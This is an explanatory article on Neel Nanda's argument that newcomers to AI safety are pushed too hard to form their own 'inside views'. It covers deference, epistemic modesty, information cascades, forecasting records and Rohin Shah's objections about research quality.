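# Neel Nanda's argument that the pressure to form inside views on AI safety is overrated

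## Inside views and the pressure on newcomers to form them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. People in the field disagree about how great the danger is and which research agenda (a programme of work built on one account of what would make AI safe) is most likely to reduce it. Newcomers have to decide how much to rely on the judgement of people already in the field and how much to work out for themselves. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), published two blog posts arguing that the communities around the field push newcomers too hard to work things out for themselves.

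*How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, published on 27 February 2022, describes how the pressure affected Nanda and what he learned from it. Nanda (2022) followed it on 17 August with *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, which offers a set of exercises. The heading "Inside Views are Overrated" appears only in the August post, where it opens a preamble that Nanda describes as mostly a compressed version of the February post and tells readers to skip if they just want the exercises. He gave himself an hour to write the August post, so the fuller reasoning is often in the earlier one.

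### What the terms mean

Nanda uses "inside view" to mean, roughly, "a clear model and argument in my head" that starts from basic, reasonable beliefs about the world and reaches a conclusion without relying on anyone's authority. The alternative is deferring, which means believing or doing something mainly because people one trusts believe or recommend it. Nanda connects inside views with gears-level models, a term from the rationality community, a loose network of people who write online about how to reason better. A gears-level model is an understanding detailed enough to show how the parts of a thing produce the result and what would change if one part changed. A person can have an inside view on whether AI threatens humanity at all, or on a narrower question, such as whether interpretability is the best way to reduce the threat.

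Suppose a student wonders whether interpretability research will make AI safer. She works through how it might help and gets stuck at one step, because she sees no reason to think the tools will work on the largest models. Based only on her own evidence and reasoning, she would give the research a 20% chance of making AI safer. That estimate is her independent impression, and her inside view is the model that produced it, including the weak step. Three researchers she trusts say 60%. If their confidence moves her to 45%, that is her all-things-considered view. If she had adopted the 60% without thinking about interpretability at all, she would simply have been deferring.

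In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) defines an independent impression as a belief that can take into account other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold the belief. So if one of the three researchers explains why the tools should scale, and the student finds the explanation sound, her independent impression goes up. Aird makes decisions based on his all-things-considered view but tries to say which of the two he is reporting, partly to prevent information cascades, in which people copy one another's beliefs and mistake each copy for new evidence. Nanda also distinguishes what he believes "by my own lights" from what he believes all things considered. According to the entry *Independent impression* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Gregory Lewis had used nearly the same wording in an essay on epistemic modesty.

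Forecasters use "inside view" in a different sense. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team designing an academic curriculum. A forecaster who takes the inside view estimates how long this will take by studying the team and the curriculum, while one who takes the outside view looks up how long similar jobs took past teams. Many people know the distinction from Philip Tetlock, co-author of the book *Superforecasting*. Nanda warns readers that he does not mean Tetlock's sense, and adds that forecasters tend to favour the outside view, whereas the rationality community has a "general vibe" that inside views are good and outside views bad. (Tetlock's published advice, in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, is milder: "strike the right balance" between the two.) Nanda is comparing a person's own reasoning with that person's trust in other people. A reader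 who misses this could mistake "Inside Views are Overrated" for the forecasters' familiar lesson about base rates, which his argument does not involve.

Usage has drifted further. *Taboo "Outside View"*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay that a commenter linked to on Nanda's first post, gives long lists of what people call outside views and inside views. It lists deference to a large group, such as the experts in a survey, as an outside view and deference to a few especially trusted people as an inside view. Nanda would not call the latter an inside view. The essay recommends dropping both terms.

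One commenter on the EA Forum made a gentler version of the complaint, calling "inside view" a more confusing and jargony way of saying "independent impression". Nanda agreed that the term was confusing jargon but wanted to keep it. He replied that his inside view is what feels true to him, while deferring feels like overriding his beliefs. When the commenter objected that an independent impression also feels true, Nanda answered that an inside view feels "deeply emotional" and an independent impression "cold and abstract". This describes his own psychology more than it defines the term, but it explains why he treats inside views as a source of motivation and distrusts the conviction that comes with them.

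### Where the pressure came from

When Nanda entered the field, he heard that he had to form his own beliefs, and that working on something because cleverer people cared about it was not good enough. He thinks people overrate inside views, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based. *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, an undated introductory answer for newcomers, calls forming an inside view "the standard advice" for aspiring researchers, policymakers and grantmakers, and for anyone else who makes strategic decisions about AI risk. Its reason is that people without a model of how things might go wrong, or right, can put effort into work that does not matter or that does harm. In a comment on Nanda's first post, an organiser of a local effective altruism group reported having started to stress inside views to its members.

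Some people who wanted more independent thinking could see how it might go wrong. In May 2020, Buck Shlegeris worried in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* that young effective altruists had become too credulous. Most members of his student group at Stanford in 2015 had been sceptical by default of what the movement's organisations thought, and he no longer got that impression from the student groups he talked to. He had also asked an AI safety researcher how a project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher had not really thought about it.

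Shlegeris described two bad cultures. In the first, people are embarrassed to say that they don't follow the arguments for the conventional wisdom, so nobody notices the flaws in it, and the newcomers who care most about careful reasoning see this and leave. In the second, a person is "a chump" for believing something because people they trust believe it, and jobs that don't call for thinking about the whole picture have low status. He wanted people to build models of whichever parts interested them without having to model everything, and he didn't want someone doing operations work to feel insecure about knowing less than a full-time researcher. He also had a method for marking the steps in an argument that one has not checked. By his own account, Nanda began to enter the field at about this time, and he encountered, or thought he encountered, the second culture.

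### What it did to Nanda

Nanda began taking AI safety seriously in the last year of his undergraduate degree. He accepted the simple arguments for it, such as that something smarter than humans is frightening, but he had little idea what people in the field did all day. His alternative was quantitative finance, a safe path that he knew he would enjoy. He describes himself as anxious and bad at handling uncertainty, and he took the message about inside views to mean that he had to work out conclusively, by himself, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research agenda was best.

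He also thought he had to do this before he graduated, because otherwise he might take a permanent research job and spend it on something second-best. But capable researchers held contradictory views about the agendas, so most of them had to be wrong. He was therefore a student with a deadline, trying to get right a question that most of the experts were getting wrong. He found this paralysing, and writes that it "almost caused me to give up on getting into the field".

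What got him out was finding that he could try the work before settling the question. He took a year off after graduating and did three internships in a row: mathematical safety work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, experiments on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Finance would still be there in a year or two if none of it suited him. A researcher at OpenAI told him that he, too, had started without clear inside views and had formed them gradually by working among researchers, which Nanda found a great help. At the end of the year he joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability under Chris Olah. He was not sure that it was his best option. A few months in, he was sure it had been a great decision, although he could still list "big holes" in his understanding where he was confused or deferring.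 (He later ended up running a team at DeepMind "by accident", as he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.)

In the August post Nanda turned this experience into a list of unhealthy beliefs that he had noticed "especially in myself". Put in the newcomer's voice, they are roughly these:

- I should be extremely stressed about forming an inside view.
- AI alignment has a single correct perspective, and with enough effort I will find it.
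- The people around me are all sure that AI safety is important. That must be because their inside views are excellent, so forming one is easy and I am being lazy.
- Deferring to anyone, on anything, is a terrible failure.
- I may not do safety work until I have a crisp, clear inside view, and if I do I am a bad person who reasons badly.

The belief about confident colleagues is mistaken, since some of them may be confident because they are deferring too. The ban on starting work without an inside view is probably the most harmful. Nanda thinks that inside views grow out of doing the work, so a newcomer who obeys the ban gives up the best way to form one. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, an unsigned set of slides that follows Nanda's posts closely, adds the belief that one has to settle all this soon.

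### How common the harm is

Nobody has measured how many people who try to form inside views have these problems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who often encourages people to build inside views, asked Nanda for his estimate under the August post. Nanda replied that he was not sure and guessed "maybe 40%". He based this on his own experience and on people who had told him that they found the process stressful or his posts useful, and he warned of "major selection bias". People who felt stressed were more likely to contact him than people who formed their views without trouble.

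A commenter on the EA Forum who had only recently become familiar with the AI safety community was surprised by how much it emphasized inside views and had started "feeling a bit like an imposter". The commenter wrote that not having an inside view felt low-status, though at least some of that feeling was probably their own anxiety.

*How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022) is a much longer account, by a Finnish data scientist called Ada in the text. She had a master's degree specialising in machine learning, about five years of experience and a volunteer role organising effective altruism in Finland. For some years she avoided the question of AI safety, telling herself that she lacked the knowledge or talent to work on it. Then she noticed that friends were adjusting their opinions to her hesitant remarks, and decided that she owed them a proper view. She read two of the three books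 people usually recommended, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and took an introductory course.

None of this gave her a settled view, and talking about the subject made her anxious. After each course meeting she felt relieved that the others had not noticed anything. She realised that she had been taking part as "me but AI safety compatible", a version of herself that used the right slang and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. New arguments changed what this version of her would say, but not her real intuitions. She also feared that her friends would think less of her if she could not explain her opinion coherently, whatever it was. She asked them, and after a few hours of talking she learned that they would still be her friends, and would not be especially surprised, if she had no worked-out view at all. She concluded that the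 expectation probably came from her and not from them.

Ada's case only partly matches Nanda's. He already accepted that AI was dangerous and was stuck on what to do about it, while she was stuck on whether to believe it. She had also dealt mostly with local enthusiasts and hardly at all with professionals. Both felt a demand from the people around them that was at least partly self-imposed. Nanda comes close to saying this when he calls the way he interpreted the message "pretty unhealthy". These anecdotes are good evidence that the pressure has hurt some people, but they don't show whether it has hurt 5% of newcomers or half.

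### What Nanda calls overrated

Nanda writes in August that people "often wildly overrate inside views", though in the same passage he calls them important and worth cultivating. He rejects outright only the "true" inside view, in which a person understands a question from first principles and defers to nobody. For example, forecasting when human-level AI will arrive requires knowledge of economics, hardware, international relations, technology financing, deep learning and politics, and he guesses that no one alive is close to expert in all of them.

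Short of that, he still recommends trying. He sees inside views as lying on a spectrum and wants people to move along it, mainly within their own specialism. In February he suggested giving perhaps 10% of one's time in the long run to strategy and high-level thinking, and more when a big career decision is near. He also gives explicit permission not to bother. Someone can be a great engineer, research assistant or operations worker, he writes, by finding a smart person they trust and doing what that person thinks best. (Shah objected that this undersells what researchers need, and Nanda largely agreed.)

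In the February post, Nanda gives four reasons for forming an inside view. The first is truth, because having an impact requires true beliefs and a person who defers may trust the wrong people. The second is the health of the community, because someone who thinks independently may notice an idea that better researchers have missed, or a hole in a popular argument. The third is motivation, because it is hard to work on something one does not believe in. The fourth is research quality, because a researcher makes many small decisions every day, and making them well requires a sense of why the work matters and what is really going on. Nanda ranks the reasons by how much he personally cares about each: "motivation > research quality = impact >> community epistemics". "Impact" is not one of his four labels, but it almost certainly stands for truth, which he introduces by saying that having an impact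 is hard.

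## Whether independent views are more accurate, and what they do for the community

The first reason Nanda lists for forming an inside view is to find the truth, but he is "pretty unconvinced by this one". He does not find it hard to identify people who are smarter than him and have thought about a problem for longer, and he can adopt their view or average the views of several of them. For example, he happily defers to Gregory Lewis on biosecurity.

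Nanda doubts that inside views are more accurate. They feel true to the people who hold them, but many capable people in AI safety hold inside views that contradict each other. Many of these people must therefore find a false view compelling, so a newcomer learns little from finding their own view compelling. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject estimated how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch 40.

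Disagreement of this kind counts against experts too, so it can't settle whether a newcomer should trust them. Nanda's August post addresses that question by comparing inside views with two crude ways of deferring to five "smart & high-status alignment researchers". A newcomer could take a majority vote of the five on every question, or pick one at random and believe everything that person believes. Nanda thinks neither method is great, but predicts that both are more accurate than "the vast majority of inside views".

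The majority view of the five can be more or less accurate than the view of one picked at random. If each has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others, the majority is right 68% of the time and a random pick 60%. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time and a random pick 40%. Taking the majority view on each question can also produce an inconsistent set of beliefs that none of the five holds.

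Nobody has tested Nanda's prediction. A test would need a record of what newcomers and respected researchers believed at the same time, on questions that now have answers. The question newcomers most want answered, which research agenda will reduce the risk, is still open. Later in the post, Nanda grants that forming an inside view probably helps a person track truth slightly better. That can be true even if his prediction is right, because an estimate that is a poor guide by itself may still improve a better one when the two are combined.

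### Lewis's case for modesty

Nanda refers readers to Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), which argues for deferring to others. Lewis's position is stronger than Nanda's. He holds that on virtually any question, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally reliable person, and less where others know more.

His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, and have discussed one at length. Adam still thinks it 80% likely to be an oak, and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knows only that they are equally reliable should say 60%, and over thousands of trees this policy would produce smaller errors than siding with either of them. Adam knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, so he should say 60% too. He shouldn't move back towards 80% because he finds the leaf shapes telling, since his 80% already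 takes them into account and he would be counting them twice.

Lewis also responds to newcomers who think the experts have made a mistake. A student on an introductory economics course learns a simple argument that a minimum wage must hurt the workers it is meant to help, then discovers that economists all know the argument but are still split on the question. They probably know something the student doesn't. If the student replies that economists are ideologically biased, Lewis asks, "How are you better?", since an amateur may well have the same biases and less knowledge.

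His practical rule is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Experts in AI safety mostly disagree. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) similarly argues that people should spread their probability for the arrival of transformative AI over a wide range of years, and that mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable way to do this. Mixing forecasts is close to Nanda's baselines, except that it preserves the disagreement a majority vote discards.

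Lewis would probably also object to Nanda's list of five. He complained in 2017 that the effective altruism and rationality communities preached independence while deferring to a few "thought leaders", and he wanted them to give more weight to experts elsewhere. He admits that choosing the right experts can require a good deal of first-hand judgement. In the early 1940s, for example, explosives experts would have said that vastly more powerful explosives were not coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said they were.

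### What a newcomer's estimate can add

Lewis compares deferring to someone more likely to be right with reading an atomic clock. Once you know what the clock shows, your sundial adds effectively nothing. This is true if the clock is nearly exact, but experts on AI are not that accurate, and they may all be wrong in the same direction.

An example with invented numbers shows how this matters. Several experts estimate some quantity, such as the year in which AI will reach a given level. Each one's error is zero on average and has variance s² (the average squared error). Because they read the same papers and talk to each other, the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The average of n such experts then has an error variance of

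s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If five experts' estimates each have variance s² and every pair has correlation 0.6, their average has variance 0.68s². Copying one expert at random gives a variance of s². A newcomer whose own estimate has variance 3s² would do much worse by relying on it alone than by doing either, as Nanda predicts.

Suppose, though, that the newcomer's errors are independent of the experts'. The best combination gives the newcomer's estimate a weight of 0.68/(0.68 + 3), or about 18%, and lowers the variance to about 0.55s². Consulting more experts of the same kind could never achieve this, because the variance of their average cannot fall below rs², here 0.6s². Lewis's rule for peers, applied to a group of six, would give the newcomer a weight of 17%, which is almost exactly the best weight even though this newcomer is much less reliable than the others. But if the newcomer's weight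 is above about 37%, the combined estimate is worse than the experts' average alone, and people who find their own view compelling may easily give it more weight than that.

The gain also depends on the newcomer's errors being independent of the experts'. If the newcomer's error has a correlation of about 0.48 with the error of the experts' average (the square root of 0.68/3), the best weight for the newcomer's estimate is zero. Someone who learned everything about AI risk from these five experts might well have errors that correlated. A person who brings different knowledge, say of chip manufacturing, is more likely to add accuracy than one who has read the field's standard reading list and come to agree with it. Neither can easily tell how much their errors overlap with everyone else's.

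### Cascades and the value of independent thinking to others

An independent view may help other people even if the person who holds it gains nothing from it. Lewis concedes that modesty could be "parasitic", because if everybody deferred, nobody would find new evidence or discover the experts' mistakes. He wants some people to build their own models and argue for them, while accepting that the consensus is more likely to be right.

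Deferring can also make the consensus less reliable. In Nanda's example of an information cascade, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob, who would have been a bit sceptical of Alice alone, sees that two people believe in it and works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three believers, although their belief rests only on Alice's judgement.

Lewis shows how this happens even to careful people. In his example, Beatrice follows his advice and moves from 40% to 60%, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, averages all three figures and gets 60%, unknowingly counting Adam's estimate one and a half times. He would have got 53% if Beatrice had told him her original 40%.

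A commenter on the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a longer chain, in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight, each announcing a blend of their own observation and the average guess so far. The more they deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Under this rule, if everyone after the first person bases half of their guess on the running average, the final average of 100 people is about as accurate as that of 40 independent guessers. If they base 90% of their guess on it, the final average is only as accurate as that of two or three independent guessers.

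These losses come from announcing the blended number, so Lewis recommends publishing one's own independent judgment and mostly keeping the all-things-considered figure for private use. One forecaster who commented on Ord's post states probabilities closer to a "non-deference view" to avoid cascades, but finds it hard to separate from the all-things-considered view because it too came from talking to many people.

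Nanda calls the community's health a "pretty legit" reason for forming inside views but would not give it more than 5% of his effort. A commenter on the February post thought this was too low. The commenter wrote that the arguments for the long-term importance of AI safety had been underdeveloped about two years earlier, and that since then many more people had published their inside views and the arguments had improved a lot.

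Nanda replied that the total benefit may have been high but had to be divided among everyone who was trying. He also thought the benefit should be judged by how much the community would lose if the people least enthusiastic about forming inside views stopped, not by the total. He guessed that a few people produce most of the benefit and that those most willing to give up are the least likely to be among them. He was not confident about this, and the commenter ended up "not very confident either way".

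Nanda asks the right question for deciding whether to excuse people from forming inside views. His answer assumes that reluctant people have less to offer, but he nearly gave up himself, which is some reason to doubt that assumption. People can be anxious about forming a view and still have a talent for it, so a community that excuses people because they are anxious will lose some good critics. Excusing them may still be worth it for their sake.

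### Whom people deferred to, and how the forecasts fared

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, the rationality community's main discussion site, answered a survey about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level. Respondents could list the three people they deferred to most, including themselves. Clarke (2023) reported in *Deference on AI timelines* that they named themselves and Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else, followed by Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

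Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who listed those three had some protection against an error by one of them, but little against an error in the assumptions or arguments they shared. This corresponds to a high r in the averaging example.

The survey was open to anyone, so the respondents were probably not typical even of forum users. They also had to decide for themselves how much checking makes a borrowed argument their own. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves and suspected that those with inside views were keener to respond, "because it's cool to say you have inside views or something". A reader suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to. If Clarke and the reader are right, the survey overstates the number of independent thinkers because of the status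 pressure that Nanda wrote about.

Many of the forecasts are now out of date. Shortly before the survey, Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, as Stein-Perlman noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), she wrote that her predictions about software engineering from that January already felt much too conservative. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November he and his co-authors expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo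 had been the most bullish of them, but that less than three months earlier his version of their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as it now appeared to below 4%.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only by a little.

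This is the closest thing to a test of Nanda's prediction, but it is a loose one, because Todd scored neither newcomers' inside views nor a panel of five safety researchers. It suggests that a member of the public would have done better to copy the experts. It also shows that averaging cannot remove an error that most of the group shares. Copying Kokotajlo in 2022 would have worked well, but a newcomer would have had to look into his and Cotra's arguments to have a good reason to prefer him.

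### Objections to deferring

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts that deferring often makes sense, since other people know more than you about many things. His *Dangers of deference* (2022) is a list of what can go wrong with it, and some of the items apply however openly and carefully a person defers. A borrowed conclusion comes without the details that produced it, so it is a poor guide to action and does not show how to respond to new evidence. Anyone who copied Kokotajlo's forecast in August 2026 had an outdated number by November and, without his model, no way of working out a new one. People who are going to defer anyway also have less reason to look for information. And if everyone acts on the same consensus, they leave other possibilities unexplored, even if each of them says honestly that they are deferring. (Nanda's own answer to that is to have researchers commit to different agendas instead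 of averaging them.)

Other items depend on people deferring blindly or without saying so. Cascades are the obvious case, since it is much harder to count Alice's view three times once Bob and Charlie know where each belief came from. Benson-Tilsen also warns that people guess a leader's beliefs from the leader's behaviour and then adopt the guess. A newcomer might see a respected researcher join an AI company and conclude that the researcher considers it safe, when the researcher had another reason or was keeping up appearances. Asking would clear up much of this, though not all of it if the researcher has a public image to protect. A careful person can also avoid choosing whom to trust by how many people already trust them. Hype and fraud are harder to classify. Checking makes them less likely to succeed, but they remain possible whenever a funder allocates money on someone else's word.

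*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, takes deferring to experts almost as far as it can go. The writer saw no way to form a better view than Kokotajlo's or Cotra's, or to tell which expert to believe. The writer half-jokingly proposed assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result, which applies Nanda's random baseline to timelines.

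The writer came to think it "naive and incorrect", but not because of any new hope of being more accurate than the experts. One reason was that blind deferring leads to groupthink in the community, and surveys and prediction markets are only as good as the independence of the people in them. Another was that someone who has copied a number cannot update it. There is also no neutral way to choose the number, because preferring superforecasters to the heads of AI companies already means valuing a record of accuracy over inside information. The writer still prefers deferring to good sources over bad ones, and deferring deliberately over deferring blindly, but ranks "something like research taste" on the questions themselves above all of these, because understanding why experts believe what they do is "super important" for doing useful work.

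## Whether good research requires an inside view

Nanda could be right that deferring to others is more accurate than holding most inside views, but a researcher might still need one. A forecaster can succeed by copying someone else's correct answer, whereas research is meant to produce something nobody knows yet, which can't be copied.

An expert's conclusion also leaves most of a researcher's decisions open. Suppose a newcomer accepts experts' judgment that interpretability is worth working on. She still has to choose a network to study, decide whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug, and judge when to abandon an idea. She makes choices like these all week, and the experts have never considered most of them. Nanda's "research quality" reason for forming an inside view is that it gives a researcher a framework for making such choices.

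Nanda separates having good research taste from knowing whether a research agenda is useful. He points out that pure mathematicians need good taste too, and that in some areas of AI safety people can do good research without making a catastrophe any less likely. A researcher could therefore have an excellent inside view of how to do interpretability research and hardly any view on whether it will help.

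Mentors can provide much of the framework. Nanda writes that ready access to Chris Olah made him a far more effective researcher, and that absorbing Olah's ways of thinking was one of his top priorities. In his account, a student slowly absorbs a mentor's framework and then builds on it. The student is still borrowing, but can use the framework on the next decision and ask the mentor for help if it fails.

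### Picking one agenda out of ten

Nanda uses a toy example to separate what he should believe from how he should work. Suppose ten good AI safety researchers all believe different things. His all-things-considered view should put 10% on each, but he would get much more research done if he picked one at random, fully adopted that person's views and pursued their research agenda. He argues that this is much better in expected value (the average result, weighted by probability), even if only one of the ten is right.

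Whether he is right depends on how progress grows with effort. Suppose one of ten agendas is right and the other nine lead nowhere, and let f(x) be the progress a researcher makes by spending a fraction x of their time on the right one. Splitting time equally among all ten yields f(0.1). Committing to one at random gives a one-in-ten chance of f(1), or 0.1·f(1) on average.

| If progress f(x) is | Splitting yields | Committing yields |
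|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x² | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| √x | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Committing is ten times better in the second row, makes no difference in the first and is much worse in the third. Nanda's example therefore depends on increasing returns, meaning that the second year on an agenda produces more than the first. This is plausible for one person starting out. A PhD takes three to six years and, on one model Nanda mentions, gives someone an expert's inside view of a tiny niche. A newcomer who divided a decade equally among ten agendas would have one year for each and might never reach the frontier of any.

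Returns probably don't increase forever, though. If spending half their time on the right agenda would achieve 80% of what a researcher could achieve full-time, then picking two of the ten agendas at random has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.1 for committing to one. The example also gives the researcher no chance to learn which agenda is right. Nanda tried three kinds of work in three internships before he settled on interpretability, which seems wiser than choosing an agenda at random on the first day.

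The calculation gives a reason to work on one agenda full-time, which a person can do while still thinking it has a 10% chance of being right. To get from there to "fully adopt their views", Nanda also needs to assume that people who keep their doubts do worse research. Perhaps many do, but someone who fully adopts the views may also be slow to notice that the agenda is failing, and these numbers imply a 90% chance that it will fail.

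The gamble looks better for the field as a whole. If ten newcomers each pick an agenda at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one picks the right one, and if they coordinate, one of them certainly does. Nanda thinks funders should support basically every AI safety researcher who has an idea for an agenda, even if he thinks the agenda is "BS". He also thinks each agenda should have enough people to carry it out well. Someone who picks the agenda that suits them best and defers on the rest helps bring this about.

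### Shah's objection

Nanda wrote in August that the obvious reason to form inside views is to form truer beliefs. Rohin Shah's reply began "No?" and said that, in his opinion, the reason is that they enable better research. He was surprised that the post mostly left this out, and he quoted a paragraph on research quality that Nanda had written in February. Shah took no side on whether deferring is more accurate, and he thought the question mostly irrelevant to doing good research.

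In Nanda's example, a newcomer called Bob asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what would be most valuable to work on. Alice says "probably robustness of neural networks", meaning their ability to keep behaving properly on unusual or hostile inputs. She has a detailed model of how AI could go wrong and a sketch of how to prevent it, but she has reduced all this to a phrase. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve robustness in a way that she did not have in mind and that is useless for her purpose.

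Shah wants Bob to work out first how solving robustness would reduce the risk. He writes that senior researchers are a tool for deciding "what to think about, rather than what to believe". Suppose Bob does this and concludes that impact regularization (discouraging an AI system from having large effects on its surroundings) is more valuable. Alice has more experience, so if Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on her. But he has to choose a project, and Shah gives him perhaps a 50% chance of valuable progress on impact regularization and perhaps 1% on robustness, where he lacks Alice's models. Robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up for the lower chance of progress, and Shah thinks it probably isn't.

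This holds even if Bob trusts Alice a great deal. Suppose only one of the two topics matters, and progress on it would be equally valuable whichever it is. Bob should then follow Alice only if he is more than about 98% sure she is right.

The 50% chance of success on impact regularization is the weak point. Bob's inexperience is the reason to bet on Alice, but it is also a reason to doubt that a project built on his own model would go well. If his chance were 10%, he should follow her when he is more than about 91% sure she is right. A few long conversations with Alice could also raise his 1% chance on robustness. If they raised it to 10% and the 50% stayed the same, robustness would have to be only five times as valuable, and research topics may easily differ by that much.

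Shah added a third option in brackets: if Alice is around to mentor Bob, he could carry out her agenda, which would probably have more direct impact than either of the other two. This is roughly what Nanda did under Olah. Shah agreed that people without inside views contribute to projects under mentors who have them, but he could not immediately think of anyone doing great independent safety research without an inside view. Nanda replied that he would give independent researchers quite different advice. So people without a mentor most need their own model, but they also have the least help building one.

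A commenter on *Ingroup Deference*, a 2023 essay by the economist Philip Trammell, made a related argument. The commenter imagined someone with a novel plan who believes it has a 90% chance of working and a payoff of $1,000. Experts put the chance at 10% and the payoff at $100. Someone who gives both opinions equal weight might average the chances to 50% and the payoffs to $550, and so value the plan at $275. The commenter preferred to calculate the plan's value under each view, $900 and $10, and average those to get $455. If the plan costs $300, it is worth pursuing only under the second method.

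The arithmetic is correct, and so is the preference for $455. But the commenter also doubted that deferring about beliefs makes sense at all. Trammell replied that the chance of success and the value of success are often correlated, and that ordinary probabilities can account for this. Suppose something sticking out of the ground may be either a treasure chest or a boulder, and the chest would be easier to dig up. The expected value of digging is the chance that it is treasure, times the chance of getting treasure out, times what treasure is worth. With a 50% chance that each view is right, his method also gives $455 for the plan. The $275 came from averaging the chances and the payoffs separately, a mistake that people who defer can avoid.

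The commenter had also claimed that defying a consensus makes a person more likely to be wrong but creates more value if they are right, and that the two effects are often about the same size. Another reader answered with the example of a pilot considering a landing method that 99% of pilots think unreasonable. The pilot would gain little from being right and could cause a disaster by being wrong. Most failed research projects waste only time and money, so researchers have more room than pilots to act on their own judgement.

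### Which jobs need one

Nanda accepted most of Shah's criticism. He strongly agreed that anyone who wants to lead alignment research needs an inside view, however accurate that view is, and said he had undersold this. He agreed less strongly about research engineers and others who contribute notably to research, and still thought it was fine for them to develop an inside view on the job or during a PhD, while doing research under a mentor.

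He also explained that he had been writing for a wider audience, including people still deciding whether to enter the field and people going into policy, operations and community building, where he had often seen a strong push for inside views. Shah was surprised. He had assumed that the post was for researchers, since he thought they obviously had the greatest need for inside views. He would ask the others only to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions.

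One test he had considered for this level of understanding is fairly hard, and plenty of competent operations staff would fail it. The person would have to describe an experiment, in enough detail for a programmer to build it today, in which an AI system with a goal pursues some subgoal that is useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. Shah thought that people often mean this level of understanding when they say "inside view", so he still endorsed what they were asking for. He would not endorse asking everyone in a less technical job for a detailed opinion on which agendas are best, robust to criticism from senior researchers. He and Nanda had partly been arguing about different demands, and Nanda's list of unhealthy beliefs suggests that at least one newcomer thought the more difficult one was expected.

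Another commenter argued that the point of an inside view is to generalise to new cases, which copied opinions fail to do. The commenter considered inside views overrated when they duplicate other people's thinking but "definitely not overrated when you're doing your own thinking". The commenter advised newcomers to follow the direction suggested by people they respect, then work out for themselves what is going on in one particular piece of the problem. Someone interpreting a certain kind of AI agent, for instance, should understand how those agents work and have a sense of how research on them has developed.

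In a further reply, a commenter objected that Nanda's preferred method may work against originality. Nanda is excited about people who can explain what their top five alignment researchers believe and why. The commenter thought this made sense for a journalist, a policy adviser or whoever was in charge of humanity's AI safety strategy, but probably not as a starting point for a researcher. New ideas come to people who know an unusual combination of facts, and someone who has absorbed everyone else's views is likely to think as they do. Nanda's apprenticeship carries the same risk, because a student who adopts a mentor's whole framework also adopts its blind spots and is then badly placed to notice them.

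Jobs outside research can also involve many small decisions like these. An administrator of LessWrong who also ran offices and retreats already felt sure that advanced AI was important and might come soon, but had no solid view on what to do about it, and so did not know which projects to support. The administrator shared Nanda's sense that all the promising approaches should get funding. But retreats have limited places, someone has to choose which posts to promote, and the people in a room need to help one another think as well as be promising individually.

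Nanda writes that community builders don't need inside views on hard technical questions, because their job is more to help others form them. This may be true of someone who runs a student reading group. The administrator could ask five experts which agendas look best, but could hardly consult them about every guest and every post. How far someone can rely on other people's conclusions seems to depend less on their job title than on how many decisions they face that nobody has already thought through.

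### When impostors are right

Nanda reassures anxious newcomers, but John Wentworth (2023) was less comforting in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*. He argued that people with impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud at one's own job, are mostly right that they are only acting the part of an expert, as in a live-action role-playing game (LARP). He said he sometimes finds this model useful, though it is probably not right in every case.

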